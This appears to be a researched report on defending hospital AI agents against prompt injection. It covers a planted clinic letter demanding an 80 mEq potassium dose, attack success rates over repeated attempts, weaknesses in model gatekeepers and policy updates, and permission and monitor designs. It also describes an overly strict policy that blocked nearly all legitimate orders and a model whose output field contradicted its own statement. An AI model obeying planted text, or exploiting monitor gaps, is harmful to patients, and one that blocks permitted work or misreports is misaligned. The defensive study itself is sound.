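Tests of ordinary software are useful because their results carry over to untested cases. If a dose calculator is right for potassium results of 3.2 and 3.4, and its code treats every value between them alike, it will be right for 3.3. This inference was never completely safe. In her software engineering conference keynote, *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) recalls that the security company CrowdStrike validated its code in February 2024 and that the code ran well for months. In July the company sent out a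 new configuration file, which is data, not code, and a flaw in the file disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers.

Every letter an agent reads can change its behaviour, and the agent may also respond differently to a letter it has handled before. Qwen, for example, placed the referral in four runs out of five. If the true failure rate is 20%, a single test passes 80% of the time, and five tests all pass 33% of the time (0.8⁵). To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to the same model and to inputs like those tested, and an attacker will look for different ones.

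MedAgentBench scores one attempt per task because a single wrong action can matter to a patient. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude from the same fact that tasks need repeated attempts, since one attempt cannot show whether a wrong action will happen again.

Shaw traces the problem to the fact that models produce predictions. Engineers can reason about what code must do, but they can only give probabilistic assurances about a model's results. She cites Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of physical systems, who argues that machine learning breaks the V-model. In this standard process, engineers divide a system's requirements into increasingly detailed specifications, then check each component against its own specification as they put the system together. Koopman objects that the process needs rigorous checks, while machine learning is probabilistic.

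Shaw proposes aiming instead for what she calls sufficient correctness. Designers decide how much confidence they need in each important property for a particular use, then choose tests that can provide it. They need more confidence when a failure would do more harm, or when a person is less likely to notice it in time. She also warns that people tend to find new uses for successful products. A hospital might test an agent that drafts orders for a doctor to sign, and later let it place orders directly. The earlier tests would not justify the new use, even if nobody had changed the agent.

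Ordinary software testing still applies to the monitor because its rules are deterministic. The monitor also checks every live order, so the hospital doesn't have to rely on a sample of past runs to predict whether the next order will stay within the limit.

### A low failure rate stays low

Engineers build reliable systems from parts that sometimes fail. If a disk has a 1% chance of failing in a year, two disks that fail independently have a 0.01% chance of both failing. This calculation works because disks fail by chance. An attacker trying to manipulate a model can try again after each failed attempt, keep the wording that worked, and send it to other hospitals.

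Prompt injection is more likely to succeed when an attacker can try repeatedly. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rates against Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, were 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ᵏ.

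| Attempts | Measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The measured success rate rises steeply with repeated attempts, but much less than independence would predict. This is probably because the test cases differ in difficulty. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the cases and no chance in the other 37%. The rates would then be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures would fit too, so the figures don't prove that any case is safe, and the rate might have kept rising after the hundredth attempt. They do show that the single-attempt rate greatly understates the danger from a persistent attacker, and that applying the textbook formula for repeated attempts to that rate overstates the danger.

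Narisetty and colleagues say that these figures come from coding tasks, but the system card that Anthropic published with the model (a developer's report on its own tests) describes Gray Swan's benchmark as a test of tool use. Gray Swan took the attacks from a public contest, selecting those that had worked on several models. One version of the benchmark contains only text planted in outside data, while another adds attacks by the user, so the 4.7% may cover both kinds of attack.

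The card reports a separate test for coding, with an automated attacker that learns from its failures. The table below lists that result with others for Anthropic's models. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's report on that model's system card, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). In the computer-use rows, the agent works through the screen as a person would.

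| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Coding, extended reasoning | 0.3% | 10.0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.5 | Operating a computer, standard reasoning | 0.7% | 28.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, extended reasoning | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's planted-text benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's planted-text benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

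Opus 5's result, from July 2026, is far better than Opus 4.5's, although the two come from different benchmarks and can't be compared directly. On the newer benchmark, attackers succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That is progress, but if the scenarios were a random sample, the result would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2%. An attacker can also spread attempts across many targets. If the 0.2% rate held for letters to clinics, someone who sent one letter to each of 500 clinics could expect one success on average.

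Attack success rates don't fall steadily from one model to the next, either. None of 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a coding test, but VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in coding, or 2.09% with added safeguards. The automated attacker may have improved between the two tests. A hospital that updates its model should measure the rate again in its own setting.

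Safeguards can lower the success rate of a single attempt without lowering the success rate over many attempts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, operated a computer with extended reasoning, Anthropic's safeguards cut the single-attempt rate from 14.2% to 9.1%. After 200 attempts, the rate was 92.9% with the safeguards and 85.7% without them. The card's 200-attempt rates for this setting are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were only 14 test cases, so that difference is probably one case.

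David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack. A monitor could also make repetition harder by suspending an agent after a few refusals. Neither measure will catch an attacker who practises on a private copy of the same model, or an attempt that the model ignores, which produces no tool call. A fixed rule offers firmer protection because repetition doesn't make it more likely to fail, so a monitor that refuses one 80 mEq order will also refuse the hundredth.

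### The part that enforces the rules is predictable

Security engineers usually rely on a small component that controls what the rest of the system may do. Narisetty and colleagues list its classical requirements: every access must pass through it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for engineers to verify. The no-execute bit in a processor shows how dependable such a component can be. It marks a region of memory as data, and the processor never runs anything stored there as a program.

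Written rules can't cover every order. A second language model could act as a gatekeeper by reading the notes and judging whether they support the drug, but its protection would be probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues ask what would become of memory protection if the no-execute bit worked only with some probability. A gatekeeper that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still lets through 1%, and an attacker can look for that 1%. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 forbidden requests succeeds would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In practice they won't be independent, and the gatekeeper may accept one particular wording nearly every time.

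Nobody can prove that a large model will always apply a policy correctly, so a model acting as gatekeeper fails the requirement that engineers can verify it. Attackers can also use automated search to find text that looks harmless but changes the model's verdict. If the gatekeeper reads the letter when judging the order, text in the letter can influence its verdict too. Hiding the letter would prevent this, but the gatekeeper may need information in it. The teams of model clinicians that Sakib and colleagues tested shared this weakness, because every member read the same planted passage. Researchers have measured how many dangerous orders model judges catch, but a good average doesn't show how a judge handles text written to deceive it.

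Christodorescu and colleagues recommend checking a model's decisions against outside information that follows fixed rules. They cite SkillFence, a system that corrected a voice assistant's misunderstandings by consulting the user's browsing history and installed apps. A hospital has better information to check against, such as laboratory results, current medication lists and the pharmacy's dose limits. Code can compare an order with these without interpreting the letter, although the comparison is only as reliable as the stored values.

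The code must also receive the order in a form its rules can check. An agent that works through the screen sends clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about potassium doses can't be applied to the coordinates of a click. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system for browser agents that instead checks the web requests those clicks produce. The rules are easier to apply when an agent uses FHIR, because a FHIR medication order has separate fields for the patient, the drug and the dose.

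A model can still be useful as an extra check if it can block an order but can't approve one that the code would refuse. It may then mistakenly delay a good order or miss a bad one, but it can't expand what the agent is allowed to do.

### Fixed boundaries around a varying process

So far the model's variability has counted as a defect. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, argue that a process can be dependable even though its inner steps vary, provided that its boundaries are fixed. They call the arrangement a Deterministic Envelope. The agent starts from an approved state and may then work in any way it likes, but its result stays provisional until it passes an exit check. Before the run, engineers write down which properties of the result matter and which conditions those properties must meet. If *y* is the result, *π(y)* its list of relevant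 properties and *C* the set of conditions, then

accept *y* if and only if *π(y)* satisfies *C*.

Two results with the same relevant properties are interchangeable, however different they look. Bellibatlu and colleagues found a harmless case in which one run labelled a referral "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and another labelled it "Orthopedic surgery referral", but both used the same procedure code. Here *π* would include the code and leave out the label.

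Mandl and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that has to make a payment program reject invalid bank account numbers. In the first of three imagined runs, the agent writes the validation code itself and meets all seven exit conditions, so the process accepts the result. In the second, it uses an outside library that the organisation hasn't approved, so the process rejects the result even though it might work. In the third, it structures the code differently but meets every condition, and the process treats the result as equivalent to the first. The agent cannot edit the acceptance tests, so it cannot use them to lower the standard for its own work.

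The paper is a design argument and reports no measurements of its own, but it cites an experiment by Dhage on agents in regulated tasks. Several common constraints had mixed effects on repeatability in that experiment, and most configurations became fully reproducible only when software also checked the agent's plan before any tool ran.

The argument works well for the potassium order. The exit conditions could require the right patient, a recent laboratory result, and a dose equal to the one the clinician's formula gives. An order for 80 mEq would then fail when the result is 3.2 mmol/L, and the engineers would not need to know whether the order came from a planted letter or an ordinary model error.

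The envelope cannot protect a property that nobody listed. In the payment example, the requirement doesn't cover account numbers in lower-case letters, so one version of the program might accept them and another reject them, and both would pass. A condition can also be wrong, even when the code is predictable. Shaw retells a case, described by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, of a chemical reactor whose computer had to "leave all controlled variables as they were" if a fault occurred. The engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers took it to mean the valve settings. When a fault occurred just after the catalyst valve had opened, the computer left the valve open and the reactor overheated.

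An exit check also doesn't help if the agent's work has already had an effect outside the envelope. The process can discard a draft order, but it can't undo a dose that a nurse has given. Mandl and colleagues therefore require software to isolate such actions, check them beforehand, or have some way to compensate for them.

They recommend autonomous use mainly where checking a result is much easier than producing it. A potassium dose qualifies because the clinician has supplied a formula. There is no formula for deciding whether a patient's symptoms justify a referral, and checking that decision takes about as much clinical judgement as making it. In such a case, they say, the exit check amounts to human judgement and the model serves as an assistant.

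## How can permissions narrow what an agent is able to write?

Code can check a potassium dose because the clinician supplied a formula for it. Many other wrong writes can be ruled out without a formula because they fall outside the agent's task. A hospital can first withhold permission for those writes, then add rules for the rest. Restrictions range from read-only access to allowing the agent to place only one order, for one patient, at one dose.

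### Read-only access

An agent that can only read can't put a wrong entry in the record, whatever text it comes across. It can still find the potassium result and tell the clinician that 30 mEq is due, and the clinician then enters the order. This saves the hospital less time than letting the agent enter the order itself. A misled agent can still suggest a wrong dose, but the clinician has a chance to question it.

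Gerlach and Fischer (2026), in *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents*, extended read-only access with a way to propose changes. They built a gateway, a program that passes information between an agent and bedside devices, and tested it with a simulated patient monitor and ventilator. The agent can read measurements and alarms but can't send commands to a device. To suggest a change, it calls one of a few tools that check the suggestion and return a verdict. Gerlach and Fischer chose the possible suggestions in advance. In their tests, the agent could propose changing the ventilator's oxygen concentration, changing its pressure at the end of each breath, or acknowledging an alarm.

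In one example, the proposal is to set a ventilator's oxygen concentration to 45%. The gateway checks that the operation is on its list for that device, that the value is between 21% and 100%, and that the device's readings are valid and recent. It then replies that the proposal has been accepted but not carried out, and that a person must approve it. Even after approval, the gateway sends nothing to the ventilator, because the part that communicates with devices can only find them and read from them.

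The researchers read all twelve of the gateway's resources and made seven tool calls, some of them invalid, and a counter recorded no attempts to operate a device. This was a small software test without physical devices, and it assumed nobody had tampered with the gateway. The range check also does little to protect the patient. Air is about 21% oxygen, so the permitted range runs from ordinary air to pure oxygen, and the clinician still has to decide whether 45% is right.

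### Access by type of record

HL7's *SMART App Launch* defines how an app gets permission to use a FHIR record. The app requests scopes, and the server decides which to grant. A scope is a short string that specifies whose data it covers, which type of entry, and which operations. The operations are abbreviated as c, r, u, d and s, for create, read, update, delete and search.

| Scope | What the app may do |
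|---|---|
| `patient/Observation.rs` | Read and search one patient's results and measurements |
| `patient/MedicationRequest.c` | Create medication orders for one patient |
| `user/*.cruds` | Do anything to any entry that the current user could do |
| `system/Observation.rs` | Read and search results across the whole health system, with no user present |

The potassium agent could do its job with the first two scopes. The server would then reject any attempt to edit the allergy list, delete an existing order or open another patient's chart. It would also block access to the outside clinic's letter, which is a DocumentReference. If the clinician wants the agent to read letters, the app needs a third scope, `patient/DocumentReference.rs`.

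A `user/` scope never gives an app more power than the user has, because the server's own permissions still apply. That is little protection when the user is a doctor who can order most drugs for most patients in a hospital, since an agent with `user/*.cruds` could do the same. The asterisk covers every type of entry, including types the server adds later, and HL7 advises developers not to request it just for convenience. In the older version of the standard, a single "write" permission covers creating, updating and deleting, so an app that needs only to add orders may also receive permission to delete them.

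Even a narrow scope covers more than most tasks need. In HL7's example, an app that records blood pressures needs `patient/Observation.c`, which also lets it add every other kind of observation. The current version of the standard allows filters, so a server can restrict an app to laboratory results, for instance. HL7 is still seeking agreement on which filters all servers should support, and classes the more complex ones as experimental. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which adapts FHIR for the United States, tells developers to request only the categories they need. It also warns that an entry with several categories is open to any app that has permission for one of them. No scope can compare a dose with a laboratory result, so the 80 mEq order would pass.

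Restricting what an agent can read can lead it to write something wrong. HL7 warns that a server may report a successful search while leaving out entries that the app isn't allowed to see. If an agent searches for allergies and receives an empty list, it can't tell whether the patient has none or the server has hidden them. When an order depends on something being absent from the chart, the hospital should either let the agent see that part of the chart or have the monitor look it up with its own permissions.

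### Typed tools instead of raw web requests

In MedAgentBench's original design, the agent writes its own web requests, including the address and all the content, so it can send an order to the wrong address. A typed tool avoids this. It is a function whose named arguments each have a declared type, such as number or text, and ordinary code turns those arguments into a web request. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, gave an agent eight such tools for MedAgentBench, one for each address the benchmark uses.

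Developers also limit an agent by choosing which tools to build. Liu and colleagues describe tools that create medication orders, service requests, appointments and messages to patients, but none that changes or deletes an existing entry. An agent with only those tools could add a wrong order but couldn't delete a recorded allergy.

A tool can cover much less than a whole record type. According to the benchmark paper *MedAgentBench* (2025), the clinician writes the request, while the hospital's system administrators supply background such as the product code for replacement potassium. A developer could put that code into a tool called `order_oral_potassium`, which takes the dose in mEq as its only argument. The model then couldn't choose the wrong drug or unit. But developers would have to build a tool for each common order, and a hospital uses too many drugs to cover them all this way. Hospitals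 will probably still need a general tool for medication orders, with rules about what it accepts.

Typed arguments make a request easier to check, but they don't make it correct. In all three repetitions of one of Gerlach and Fischer's tests, the model GPT-OSS 20B wrote that no alarm was active but set the active-alarm field to "true". A program that read only the field would have received the wrong answer.

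### One patient per session

SMART can tie an app to a single patient. When a clinician opens the app from a chart, the server sends the app that patient's identifier along with its access token. Every `patient/` scope the app holds then covers only that patient, and nothing the model writes can change this. The server would therefore reject wrong-patient requests like those Ghafouri created. This doesn't protect against a clinician opening the wrong chart. An agent that works through many charts overnight under `system/` scopes isn't restricted to one patient, so the monitor would have to assign a patient to each job.

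*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses a weaker method. Its rule treats the first patient whose identifier appears in a session as the right one and blocks later requests about anyone else. If the agent starts with the wrong patient, the rule blocks requests for the correct patient's chart.

### Limits on content and repetition

Once the server or the tool has fixed the record type and the patient, the monitor can check individual fields. For example, the rules that Mondl and colleagues wrote for MedAgentBench require a medication order to have the status "active", identify the drug by its US product code, and state the timing, route and amount of each dose. The order's date must be within an hour of the current time. A separate rule forbids backdating unless the user asked for it.

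Two more rules block repeated orders. One blocks an order that duplicates an earlier successful order in the same session. The other blocks a repeat of an order that returned an error, because the first attempt may have taken effect anyway. The program recognises a duplicate medication order by comparing the text that names the drug, so a second order that named the same drug differently could pass.

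### Checks on the state of the record

Other rules depend on what the record already contains. The potassium agent should order a replacement only if the record has a recent, low potassium result. The monitor needs to fetch that result itself, since an agent misled by a letter may report a false one. Similarly, Hong and colleagues' server looks up a patient in the database before accepting a write. Mondl and colleagues applied their rules to recordings of past runs, so they could check only whether the agent had retrieved the patient earlier in the run.

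A check is much weaker if it relies on what the user or agent says rather than on the record itself. One of Mondl and colleagues' rules requires an allergy review before any medication order, but it only searches the user's earlier messages for wording such as "allergy" or "reviewed" and never checks the allergy list. They also describe a check on Hong and colleagues' server that requires an argument called `purpose` to contain the words "patient care". The agent fills in that argument, so a manipulated agent could pass the check by including them.

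The record can also change between the check and the write. A new potassium result might arrive just after the monitor has read the old one. Gerlach and Fischer's gateway deals with this by linking each proposal to a numbered version of the device's state. In a test, it rejected a proposal based on version 1 because version 2 had replaced it. It also repeats its checks at approval, and a person's approval can't override a failed check.

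### The potassium order as one condition

These limits can be combined for the potassium case. Let *r* be the agent's request and *p* the patient whose chart the clinician opened. Let *K* be that patient's latest laboratory potassium result in mmol/L, which the monitor fetches, and *n* the number of potassium orders in the record since that result. The 24-hour limit below is invented for the example, and ∧ means "and".

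```
allow r  if and only if

    type(r) = new MedicationRequest
  ∧ patient(r) = p
  ∧ drug(r) = oral potassium  ∧  unit(r) = mEq
  ∧ K < 3.5  ∧  age(K) ≤ 24 hours
  ∧ dose(r) = (3.5 − K) ÷ 0.1 × 10
  ∧ n = 0
```

Suppose the result is 3.2 mmol/L and two hours old. The table shows how the condition applies to three requests. The first is the correct order, and the second is the order demanded in the planted letter. The third is a repeat of the first, which the agent sends because the first order succeeded but the server's reply was lost.

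| Condition | 30 mEq | 80 mEq, from the letter | 30 mEq, sent again |
|---|---|---|---|
| New medication order for patient *p* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oral potassium, in mEq | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result is low and recent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dose equals 30 mEq | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| No potassium order since the result | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Verdict | Allow | Block | Block |

The first and third requests are identical, and the monitor can distinguish them only by checking the record. Limits on fields alone would therefore let a patient receive the dose twice.

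The dose line needs careful programming because computers store most decimals inexactly. Many programming languages calculate (3.5 − 3.2) ÷ 0.1 × 10 as slightly less than 30, so a monitor that required exact equality would block the correct order. The programmer can avoid this by working in whole tenths: 35 − 32 = 3, and 3 × 10 = 30.

The condition is also only as reliable as *K*. A false potassium value in a letter has no effect, because the monitor reads only laboratory results. But permissions that are safe separately may be dangerous together. If the hospital has also given the agent `patient/Observation.c` so that it can record blood pressures, the agent could use that scope to add a false potassium result of 2.7, and the formula would then require 80 mEq. To prevent this, the monitor could count only results from the laboratory's own system, or the hospital could give the two jobs to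 separate agents.

### How much of a policy can code enforce?

Hong and colleagues examined how many of an agent's rules could be enforced by code. They reviewed 80 benchmarks, few of which stated rules precise enough to check, and chose two that did, one for an airline's customer service agent and one for a car's voice assistant. They added MedAgentBench to include a field with higher stakes. Because it has no safety rules, they had language models write 88.

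They then set aside statements that weren't rules for the agent, such as background information or requirements for the wider system. They judged whether ordinary code could enforce each remaining rule.

| Agent | Rules considered | Enforceable by code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| Car voice assistant | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 60% |
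| All three | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Simple measures were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable rules (95%). Most of these measures compared a tool's arguments with stored data. The others restricted the format of the model's output, asked the user to confirm in a fixed way, or replaced the model's reply with a prepared one. The remaining five rules, all medical, needed code that tracked the order of actions or where information could flow.

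Code couldn't enforce rules that govern tone, forbid making up information, or depend on common sense. It also couldn't enforce some procedural rules, such as collecting a customer's details before discussing the trip. Developers can sometimes replace a vague rule with a cruder one that code can check. For example, the airline agent should offer compensation only when a customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest that code could block the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but the tools would then stay blocked for a customer who phrases the request differently.

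The 60% for medical records is the most relevant figure here, but it describes rules that no hospital has adopted. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 of the 88 rules. For the other 38, the researchers used GPT-5 in an automated hazard analysis, a method that starts from possible harms and derives rules to prevent them. This produced 5,138 candidate rules, which they sampled, merged and split. They automated the process to keep their own preferences out of it, so no expert judged the results. A hospital's pharmacists might write more rules about doses and drug interactions, many of which code could enforce.

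### What the checks changed on MedAgentBench

The researchers next tested GPT-5 on MedAgentBench's 300 tasks in three setups: raw web requests, typed tools, and typed tools with checks. The model's instructions always included the full policy. The researchers also wrote adversarial tasks in which the user tries to talk the agent into breaking a rule, and tested a sample of 50. They counted a run as unsafe if it broke any rule they had turned into a check.

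| Setup | Unsafe runs, ordinary tasks | Ordinary tasks completed | Unsafe runs, adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web requests | 39% | 64% | 78% |
| Typed tools | 23% | 59% | 62% |
| Typed tools with checks | 0% | 67% | 0% |

The zeros are guaranteed because the checks reject every request that breaks a coded rule, and the researchers counted only violations of those rules. They coded 23 of the 88 rules. Of the other enforceable medical rules, the benchmark already enforced one, and ten needed medical knowledge that the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage unit for each drug. A run in the last row could therefore still have contained a wrong dose.

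The first two rows are more informative. GPT-5 had the rules in its instructions and still broke them in 39% of ordinary runs with raw requests. Typed tools reduced this to 23% before any check had blocked anything. These percentages don't measure dangerous orders, because some checks needed information that the original tools didn't ask for, and the researchers counted a run as unsafe if the agent couldn't supply it when asked. They also couldn't classify about 10% of the ordinary runs with raw requests.

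The agent's completion rate rose from 59% with typed tools alone to 67% with checks, a statistically significant difference, even though checks could have blocked work it needed to do. The gain over raw requests, from 64% to 67%, could easily be chance. Checks also raised the car assistant's completion rate from 59% to 72%, but made no significant difference for the airline agent. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped, because an agent whose request was blocked learned which rule it had broken and could try again instead of finishing with a wrong result.

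In the adversarial tasks, all the pressure came from the user, and none came from instructions planted in a letter. This shouldn't matter for most checks, since a deterministic check returns the same result for a request whoever persuaded the model to send it. The exception is a check that relies on the agent's own statements, such as the one on `purpose`.

### A policy that blocked almost every write

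Coding rules by hand takes time, and Hong and colleagues coded only about a quarter of the medical policy. Mondl, Maisel and Brock, of the security company Sondera, tried to automate the work using the same 88 rules. One language model translated the rules into Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services. Ordinary software checked the translation for errors and contradictions, and another model judged whether it kept the original meaning. They also had a model copy further restrictions from Hong and colleagues' server code. They then replayed recorded MedAgentBench runs and counted how many the new rules would have blocked.

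| Setup in the recorded run | Runs with a write that the rules blocked, ordinary tasks | Runs with a write that the rules blocked, adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web requests | 89 of 89 | 34 of 34 |
| Typed tools | 79 of 84 | 33 of 33 |
| Typed tools with checks | 85 of 86 | 32 of 32 |

The rules blocked every write on the adversarial tasks, but they also blocked 94% to 100% of the runs with a write on ordinary tasks, where a clinician had made a legitimate request.

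The study's count of how often each rule fired helps explain this. The rule requiring the agent to restate the patient's identity before a write and the rule requiring the user to confirm the content each fired 416 times. The counts match because both rules check the same condition, that the agent has restated the identity and the user has just confirmed. Across the recordings, 358 runs contained a write, so these two rules probably account for most of the blocks. Some users may have confirmed in a way the replay program failed to recognise, since Hong and colleagues' server has a tool for requesting confirmation and the rules still blocked nearly every write there.

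Another rule fired 280 times because it requires any priority stated in a service request to be "stat", meaning immediate. The researchers copied this rule from the server code, which follows the benchmark's data, and it is separate from the 88 rules. The translated policy also forbids "stat" unless the user asked for urgency. Under both rules, the agent couldn't place a referral marked as routine. The software that looked for contradictions might not have caught this, because an urgent request can satisfy both rules.

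A third common cause was a rule, triggered 346 times, that forbids further tool calls after an error. The rule is meant to stop the agent from guessing, but it would also prevent the corrections that Hong and colleagues credit for the higher completion rate.

The policy also affected reading. With typed tools, the rules blocked 173 of the 300 ordinary runs. Of those, 79 contained a write and the other 94 only read from the record. The rule about errors may explain some of those 94 blocks, as may a rule against requesting more than 50 entries in one search, which fired 139 times.

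Mondl and colleagues say they measured how much of the policy their rules enforce, not how useful the agent remains. A single rule that denied every write would score 100% throughout the table. A replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, when it might have asked the user to confirm and then completed the order. The study does show that automatic translation can cover more of a written policy than the 23 hand-coded rules. To show that a hospital could use the result, the researchers would need to run the agent live and report how many legitimate orders got through. They warn that developers tend to switch off protections that interfere too often.

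More coverage didn't protect against wrong doses either. The Cedar rules require an order to state a dose, but none of them checks its size, so a confirmed and correctly dated order for 80 mEq would satisfy them. Hong and colleagues also left out the rules that needed knowledge of individual drugs, so neither study tested a dose limit like the one in the potassium condition.

### Rules written for each task

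A single policy for all tasks has to allow everything that any of them needs. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model instead writes a policy for each task, and ordinary code enforces it. A policy is a list of rules, each of which names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids the call. For each call, the code checks the "forbid" rules for that tool first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks the call if no rule matches. It can then stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message explaining the refusal so that the agent can try something else.

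The model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any untrusted text. In the potassium case, the policy might allow searches of one patient's laboratory results and an order of up to 100 mEq of oral potassium for that patient. Since no rule mentions the allergy list, the program would block any attempt to edit it. The hospital can also write a fixed policy that applies to every task. The program checks this policy first, and a task's own policy can't permit anything the fixed policy forbids.

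An agent often discovers what it needs only as it works, so the model can propose a new policy after each step. By then the agent may have read a planted instruction. If *A(P)* is the set of tool calls that the current policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*,

which means that *P′* allows nothing that *P* did not. To test this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If it finds one, the change needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

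Suppose the agent reads the result of 3.2 mmol/L and the model proposes to replace "up to 100 mEq" with "exactly 30 mEq". This change only removes permissions, so it takes effect at once. If a letter causes the model to propose access to the allergy list, the solver detects the extra permission and the approver can refuse it. In Shi and colleagues' tests on everyday tasks such as banking and email, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of the updates needed approval.

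According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), Progent's main limitation is that it checks only tool calls, so it does not address attacks on the agent's text output, such as its answer to a clinician. Its guarantees also depend on correct and complete policies, and text planted in a tool's result may lead to an update that relaxes those policies.

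An update can relax the policy only if the approver accepts the change, so a hospital that approved every update automatically would lose this protection. Hong and colleagues object to task-specific policies more generally, because the quality of model-written rules depends on the model, and few users could write precise rules for every request themselves.

Shi and colleagues consider it safe to narrow a policy automatically because narrowing only removes permissions. In a medical record, though, the remaining permission may be the wrong one. If the letter caused the model to replace "up to 100 mEq" with "exactly 80 mEq", the solver would accept the change, since the old policy already allowed 80. The program would then block the correct order for 30 mEq and allow the planted order for 80 mEq.

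The hospital could prevent this by not letting the model choose the dose. Progent's rules compare arguments with fixed values and can't look up a laboratory result, but ordinary code could fetch the result, calculate the dose and put 30 mEq into the rule. Where no formula exists, the policy has to allow a range of doses, and Shi and colleagues say Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs.

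## Can the agent's steps be fixed before it reads untrusted text?

A permission policy checks each tool call separately, but the model still decides what to call next. In the usual agent loop, the model makes that decision after reading the latest result, so any text in the result can affect it. A program's control flow is the choice and order of its actions, as distinct from the values those actions use. In the potassium case, looking up a result and then placing an order is control flow, while 3.2 and 30 are values.

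An agent can settle its control flow before it reads untrusted text. A model receives only the clinician's request and lists the actions the task needs. Code then carries out that list and accepts no additions after the agent opens a letter. A sentence planted in the letter may still change a value that a later action uses. But if the list contains one potassium lookup and one potassium order, no letter can make the agent delete an allergy or order an opioid. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, call this control-flow integrity, a term from older software security meaning that an attacker can't divert a program from the paths its programmer laid out.

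A plan gives no protection unless code enforces it. In a common design, one model writes the plan and a second carries it out, choosing each tool call as it goes. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that nothing in this design forces the second model to follow the plan. If that model reads a letter during one step, it may then do anything its tools allow. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the second model only the tool that the current step needs. They also suggest having a person or another program check the plan before anything runs. The check is easier to do well then because no untrusted text has influenced the plan yet.

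### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to restrict an agent. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. These restrictions mean that none of the agents can do every kind of task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees.

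In the action-selector pattern, the model turns a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results. A hospital might offer "show the latest potassium" and "replace potassium by the standard protocol". Text in the chart can't reach the model, but the agent also can't react to what an action returns, and developers have to foresee every request.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model fixes a list of tool calls beforehand, and the agent can use the results only within those calls. For a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss, the list would be one calendar lookup and one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry could change the body of the email but couldn't make the agent send a second one. The agent can no longer choose its next step based on what it has read.

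In the map-reduce pattern, a separate copy of a model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no. Code, or another model, then combines the answers. A hospital could use this to search forty letters for mentions of kidney disease, and a malicious letter could falsify only its own answer. The method suits only tasks that can be split by document, and it loses whatever doesn't fit the permitted answers.

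Simon Willison's dual LLM pattern divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools without ever seeing untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as `$VAR$`, and the privileged model can pass that name to a tool without seeing the answer. The privileged model therefore can't adapt its plan to the answer, and an attacker may still control what the answer says.

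Code-then-execute extends this approach by having the planning model write a complete program, which may include loops, conditions, tool calls and questions for a quarantined model. A program can handle more situations than a list of steps, but the planning model has to foresee them, and altered values still pass through the program.

Context minimisation removes text from the model's input once it is no longer needed, mainly to counter attacks in the user's own message. In one of the paper's examples, a model summarises a patient's symptoms, a database or doctor supplies a diagnosis, and a model explains it to the patient. The system deletes the patient's original message before the explanation step, so an instruction in that message can't directly affect the explanation. However, the explanation can't address anything the summary left out. The summary could also contain an injected instruction,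 so the paper suggests using a structured summary with no free text.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the patterns with ten case studies, in which they discuss designs but don't measure them. They recommend combining patterns, but none of the patterns can correct a wrong dose that the agent takes from a letter.

### CaMeL

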